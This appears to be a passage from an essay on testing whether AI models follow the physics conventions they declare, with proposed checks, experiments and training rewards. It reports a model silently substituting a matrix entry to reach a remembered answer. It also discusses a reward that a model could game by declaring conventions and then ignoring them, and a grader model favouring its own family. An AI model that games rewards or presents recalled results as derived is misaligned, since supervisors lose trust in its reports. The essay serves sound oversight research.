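A calibration question is a short problem whose answer depends on the convention. For a particle at rest, p² is m² in the mostly-minus signature and −m² in the mostly-plus one. The trace of a generator squared is 1/2 or 2, depending on how the generators are normalized. For the Fourier convention, the problem can be to find the three-dimensional transform of a delta function, an infinitely narrow spike whose integral is 1. If the spike is at the origin, its transform is 1 when the forward transform has no prefactor, and (2π)^(−3/2), or about 0.063, when the forward and inverse transforms split the factor of (2π)^(−3) evenly.

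The answer to that last question is also 1 when the convention puts the 2π in the exponent, because the exponent is zero at the origin. Moving the spike a distance a along one axis distinguishes the two conventions, because the answer becomes e^(−ika) or e^(−2πika). It also shows the sign of the exponent. The question should also specify that the spike integrates to 1, since *Black Hole Dynamics at Fifth Post-Newtonian Order* uses a delta function that already includes the factors of 2π.

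A right answer shows that the model understands the declaration, but the model may still not apply it twenty lines later. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026), for example, tested how models that read images respond when the stated size of a reference object changes. Two of the models knew the relevant law when the question asked for a ratio, but didn't apply it when the answer had to be in meters.

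It is therefore better to check the derivation's own formulas for consistency. The denominator of the propagator has to be zero for a real particle. The planted line p² = +k² uses the rule p² = −E² + k², which gives p² = −m² for a particle at rest. Substituting this into the denominator p² − m² gives −2m² instead of zero, so the planted line and the propagator use different signatures. If the scalar is massless, however, −2m² is also zero and the test can't detect the mismatch. The supervisor then has to ask about p² in the static exchange, where it is −k² or +k² depending on the signature.

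### Known limits and signs

Physicists already check their results against facts they know independently. Scalar exchange between like sources is attractive, and if the scalar has mass m, the force fades beyond a distance of 1/m. Physicists can detect a wrong signature by checking for attraction when the scalar is massless and for the fading force when it is massive.

The other three departures don't change the sign or range of the potential, so finding them requires checking its numerical value. For the electric part, two unit charges a femtometer apart should have a repulsive potential energy of 1.44 MeV. Using the Gaussian charge gives 0.11 MeV, and the wrong Fourier factor gives 22.7 MeV if the model uses the same transform for the photon. The scalar part has no measured strength to compare with, but its integral over all space must equal its momentum-space value at zero momentum, −g²/m².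 With the wrong Fourier factor, the integral is 15.7 times that value.

Neither check detects that the derivation used the Pauli matrices as generators instead of half the Pauli matrices. The error leaves the sign and shape of the scalar potential unchanged. It also makes both the sum over space and the value at zero momentum four times too large, so they still match. Only comparing the result with a measured coupling, or inspecting the generators, would reveal the error.

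### Two derivations under opposite conventions

In the last test, a model derives the same convention-independent quantity twice, for example with (+,−,−,−) and then with (−,+,+,+). If only one run mixes signatures, one run gives an attractive potential and the other doesn't. A second run that splits the Fourier factor evenly between the transform and its inverse, or that uses Gaussian charge, would expose missing or extra constant factors caused by mixing those conventions.

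To catch a convention error, a test must compare a quantity that the convention affects. *Curvature Reconstruction and Tensor Polarizations in Isospectrality-Breaking Black-Hole Perturbations* (2026) deals with the vibrations of disturbed black holes. Choosing a different orientation changes the overall sign of one class of waves, but not the poles, which give the frequencies and decay times. The frequencies should therefore agree whatever the convention, so comparing them can't detect a wrong sign in the waves.

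The static sources raise a similar problem. If a second run uses generators twice as large, it needs half the coupling g to describe the same physics. If a supervisor gives both runs the same g, two correct derivations will disagree by a factor of 4. Comparing ratios, such as the ratio of the potentials at two distances, avoids converting g but cancels every constant factor, so it misses three of the four planted errors.

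Agreement between the two runs is weak evidence when both come from the same model. The final formula for the potential is the same in both signatures, so a model that remembers it can write it at the end of each run, whatever the steps in between. In QFT-Bench, Liu and colleagues found a case like this, in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick derived 28h² + 8h for one entry of a matrix, put 8h² + 4h into the matrix without explanation, and got the right determinant. A second run that recalled the same entry would have agreed with the first.

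The model can also recall the same wrong formula in both runs. In the SU(2) variant, the textbook formula lacks the factor of 1/4, so two runs that differ only in signature could both end with it and agree on a potential four times too strong. If the second run also uses the larger generators, the recalled formula is right in that run and wrong in the other, and converting g between the two conventions exposes the difference. Opposite conventions are most useful when they change the form of the answer.

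Testing a model by rewording the problem has the same weakness. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) gave a Qwen model a problem about an object moving in a circle, in four versions that differed only in the temperature of a nearby wall. The correct force is 18 newtons, but the model answered 6 newtons every time, which is what the formula gives if the speed isn't squared. When the wall was at 18 °C, the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer fell by a factor of about 10. Comparing only the four answers would not have shown that the irrelevant number affected the model.

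### What each test finds

The table assumes that the model writes out its steps, that it makes only one departure, and that a second run doesn't repeat it.

| Departure | Formula comparison | Calibration of the derivation's formulas | Limits and signs | Second derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong signature | Yes | Yes, but the question about a particle at rest fails for m = 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong Fourier factor | Yes | Yes, with the delta function | Only with a known strength or the sum over space | Yes |
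| Wrong unit of charge | Yes, if the number appears | Yes, by asking for e²/4π | Only with a known strength | Yes, if both runs give numbers |
| Wrong normalization | Only if the declaration covers generators | Yes, with the trace | No | Yes, after converting g |

A wrong sign in the Fourier exponent doesn't change this potential, so a supervisor has to test for the error with an interaction that contains a derivative. According to *Euclidean Correlation Functions in Quantum Gravity* (2025), a derivative at y contributes −ik when the waves are e^(ik(x−y)), and +ik when the exponent has the opposite sign.

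Two departures from the declaration can also cancel. Suppose a model declares (+,−,−,−), then writes the mostly-plus propagator −i/(p² + m²) and substitutes the mostly-plus p² = +k². The potential is correct, so checks on the result miss both departures, though comparing the formulas with the declaration finds them. The departures still matter because the declaration at the top of the page is wrong for the propagator. A later agent that copies the propagator and follows the declaration will mix signatures, as in the GPD example of the mislabeled project folder.

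A partial cancellation is harder to deal with. The wrong Fourier factor makes the electric repulsion 15.7 times too strong, and the Gaussian charge makes it 12.6 times too weak. Together they give 1.80 MeV instead of 1.44, an error of 25%, which would pass as a rough estimate. If a supervisor then corrects the Fourier factor alone, the result drops to 0.11 MeV, and the supervisor might well undo the correction because it made the answer much worse.

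### Do errors disappear or move?

Whether a declaration is worthwhile depends on a simple comparison. With a declaration, the errors that remain are

wrong results from wrong declarations + departures that the tests miss.

Without one, they are the cases of mixing that ordinary checks miss. The following numbers are invented and refer to 1,000 derivations.

| Invented numbers | Nothing declared | Familiar convention declared | Unusual convention declared |
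|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from a wrong declaration | – | 10 | 25 |
| Derivations with mixing or a departure | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Of these, found by checks | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Errors left | 70 | 20 | 70 |

In the middle column, the model rarely departs from a convention it would have used anyway, and the declaration helps the checker find three quarters of the departures. Errors fall from 70 to 20. In the last column, the convention is unfamiliar and many formulas need conversion. The checker finds half of the departures, but 45 remain. Another 25 derivations follow a wrong declaration, which brings the total back to 70.

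Without any checks, the familiar declaration would still cut the errors from 100 to 50, but the unusual one would raise them to 115. So a declaration that is hard for the model to follow could increase errors if nobody tests whether the derivation kept to it.

The account leaves out false alarms. In the middle column, 950 derivations are correct. A checker that wrongly flagged 5% of them would produce about 48 false alarms along with the 30 real errors it found, and a busy supervisor might start to ignore both.

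### How well models follow rules that they have stated

Nobody has measured all the quantities in this account on one set of problems. QFT-Bench comes closest to measuring how often derivations depart from the stated conventions, with strong-prior errors in 1% to 4% of short answers. But its problem writers set the conventions, so it has no wrong declarations.

Zhang's experiment includes both kinds of error, although it concerns laws of physics and not conventions. Each model wrote its own rules, and a new session had to apply them using only that text. In a world where force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, none of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with a ratio from standard physics. In "Decay World", where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, the direction was always right, but 23 of 60 ratios were wrong. The most common error was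 to let the energy decay at 1% per second and calculate the other quantities from it. For a weight on a spring, whose energy depends on the square of its swing, this would reduce a 10-centimeter swing to 6.1 centimeters after 100 seconds, while the rule gives 3.7.

This resembles a wrong factor in a derivation, since the answer has the right sign and looks reasonable. But not all of the 23 cases are departures from the written rules. The judges had already found fault with the rules in 11 of the 15 Decay World runs, so some of the wrong ratios may have followed from them. In the other invented world, Claude twice dropped or distorted a correct rule when rewriting its rules more precisely, so an agent that passes on a declaration should copy it word for word.

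In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models understood a condition and whether they obeyed it. They altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", and a model reinterpreted this as temporary so that it could apply the Fibonacci sequence. On altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B understood the new condition more often than the ordinary model it was built from (82% against 76%). Of the problems whose condition each model understood, however, QwQ-32B solved a smaller share (49% against 59%). This difference may be due to chance, since each accuracy has an uncertainty of about 7 points.

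In the wrong answers, the share of paragraphs that resembled the familiar solution grew as the reasoning went on. Accuracy hardly fell until that share reached about 40%, but a single line with the wrong signature is enough to make a derivation wrong. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date, but the growth during reasoning is a reason to check the end of a long derivation at least as carefully as the start.

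Much stronger models still make such errors occasionally. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems with web access, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. One of Claude's failures came from using the initial data in a related paper instead of the data in the prompt, a mistake it didn't make without web access. GLM-5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the set.

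### The missing experiment

To find out whether declarations reduce errors, someone would have to give models the same problems under different conditions:

1. no declaration and no stated conventions;
2. a declaration that the model writes itself;
3. an unusual convention that the supervisor imposes, such as mostly plus with an evenly split Fourier factor and generators with a trace of 2;
4. the same unusual convention, enforced by a tool that writes the formulas.

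A fifth group with an imposed but common convention would be useful. Without it, a difference between groups 2 and 3 could come either from the convention being unusual or from someone else having chosen it.

The final answers have to be convention-independent, or group 1 would have no single right answer. Numerical answers are easiest to grade, such as an energy in MeV at a given distance, with each coupling defined by a measurable quantity. Chandra and colleagues graded numerical answers but discovered after the final runs that two of their 50 prompts hadn't fully specified the conventions. In several other problems, an apparent error by Astra turned out to be an error in the expert's solution.

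The graders then have to locate the first wrong step, because later steps may be wrong only because of it. In a vibrating-string problem in *PHYRD* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max calculated the frequencies correctly but took their sum as the energy, omitting an extra factor required by the problem's choice of time variable. The omission also made the next expansion wrong, but only the energy step departed from the stated choice.

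*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* describes how hard it is to check derivations automatically. When a model read an entire derivation of more than 10,000 tokens, it attributed the failure to errors in attempts that the writer had abandoned. When it read one line at a time, it lacked the context to judge the line. The method that worked starts by dividing a reference solution into steps. It then deletes repetitions and abandoned attempts from the derivation without rewriting anything, and compares the remaining 5 to 15 steps with the reference.

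This method needs two changes for the proposed experiment. The reference solution must be available in every convention the experiment uses, or the comparison will flag legitimate differences. The deletion must also leave the declaration in place. The labels could correspond to the places where errors can enter: a wrong declaration, a departure from the declared convention, a result imported without conversion, or a tool setting or final answer that uses another convention.

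The experimenters should fix the rules for labeling errors in advance, because the counts can depend heavily on them. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested models on instructions for particle-physics software and sorted the failures into physics errors and syntax errors. Under one rule, 187 of about 306 failures included a physics error, and under a stricter rule only 41 did. In the tool group, the experimenters should count rejected commands separately from wrong conventions. They should also plant known departures from the declared conventions in correct derivations, which is the only way to learn what share the checker misses.

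Some evidence suggests the tool group will do better. *Code over Words* (2026) tested Llama 3 models on games with unusual rules, using a score that is negative when a model's ordinary associations override the rule. The 70-billion-parameter model scored −0.18 when the rules were in plain language and +0.29 when they were in code. Stating a convention as a line of code might therefore help even without a tool to enforce it, though these models are old and the games aren't physics.

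A further check would show whether a declaration affects the derivation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls a reasoning step decorative if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. On one medical question, Claude Opus gave two steps and GPT-5.4 gave five, and all of them were decorative. To test a declared metric signature, an experimenter could stop the model after the first few lines, change (+,−,−,−) to (−,+,+,+), and let it continue. The physical answer should stay the same, so the experimenter would have to check whether the formulas change. Deleting the declaration would be less informative, because a model that had declared its usual convention would keep using it anyway.

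The experiment would have to be large. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 5% one takes about 430 derivations per group, and distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. Four groups of 2,300 would cost about $21,000 at the $2.33 per problem that Chandra and colleagues paid for Astra. Longer derivations would cost more, but they would also give a model more steps at which it could depart from its declaration.

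### Rewarding declarations in training

A company that wanted its models to declare conventions could reward them for it in training. A program could easily check whether a declaration is present, just as it can check for other required elements. In QFT-Bench, for instance, a correct solution by Sonnet 5 failed because it lacked the required box. Checking whether the derivation follows the declaration takes the tests described above.

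Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reward is 0.2 for a declaration and 0.8 for a correct answer. A model that writes a declaration, ignores it and recalls the textbook result earns the full 1.0, the same as a model that reaches the correct answer by following its declaration. Even a wrong answer earns 0.2 if it starts with a declaration. Training with this reward would make declarations more common but no more reliable, and supervisors who had learned to trust them would be worse off.

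*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) scores papers that AI agents write about research projects they have carried out. A paper gets zero unless it passes every numerical check and meets every essential requirement, so quality cannot make up for a failure. Papers that pass then earn points for quality. A training reward could likewise drop to zero whenever the checker finds a departure from the declared conventions.

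Such a rule would also give a model an incentive to declare less, always choose the most familiar convention, or leave out steps, because each makes a detected departure less likely. Even without this incentive, GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of medical questions with a single token in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. The training problems would therefore have to specify which conventions a declaration must cover, impose unusual ones at random, and count a missing step as a failure.

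The choice of checker matters too. When You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade some of the papers, it was more lenient towards models from its own family. If the checker also shares the trained model's habits, it will miss that model's reversions to textbook formulas, and training will reward them. No published training run seems to compare a reward for declaring conventions with a reward for obeying them.
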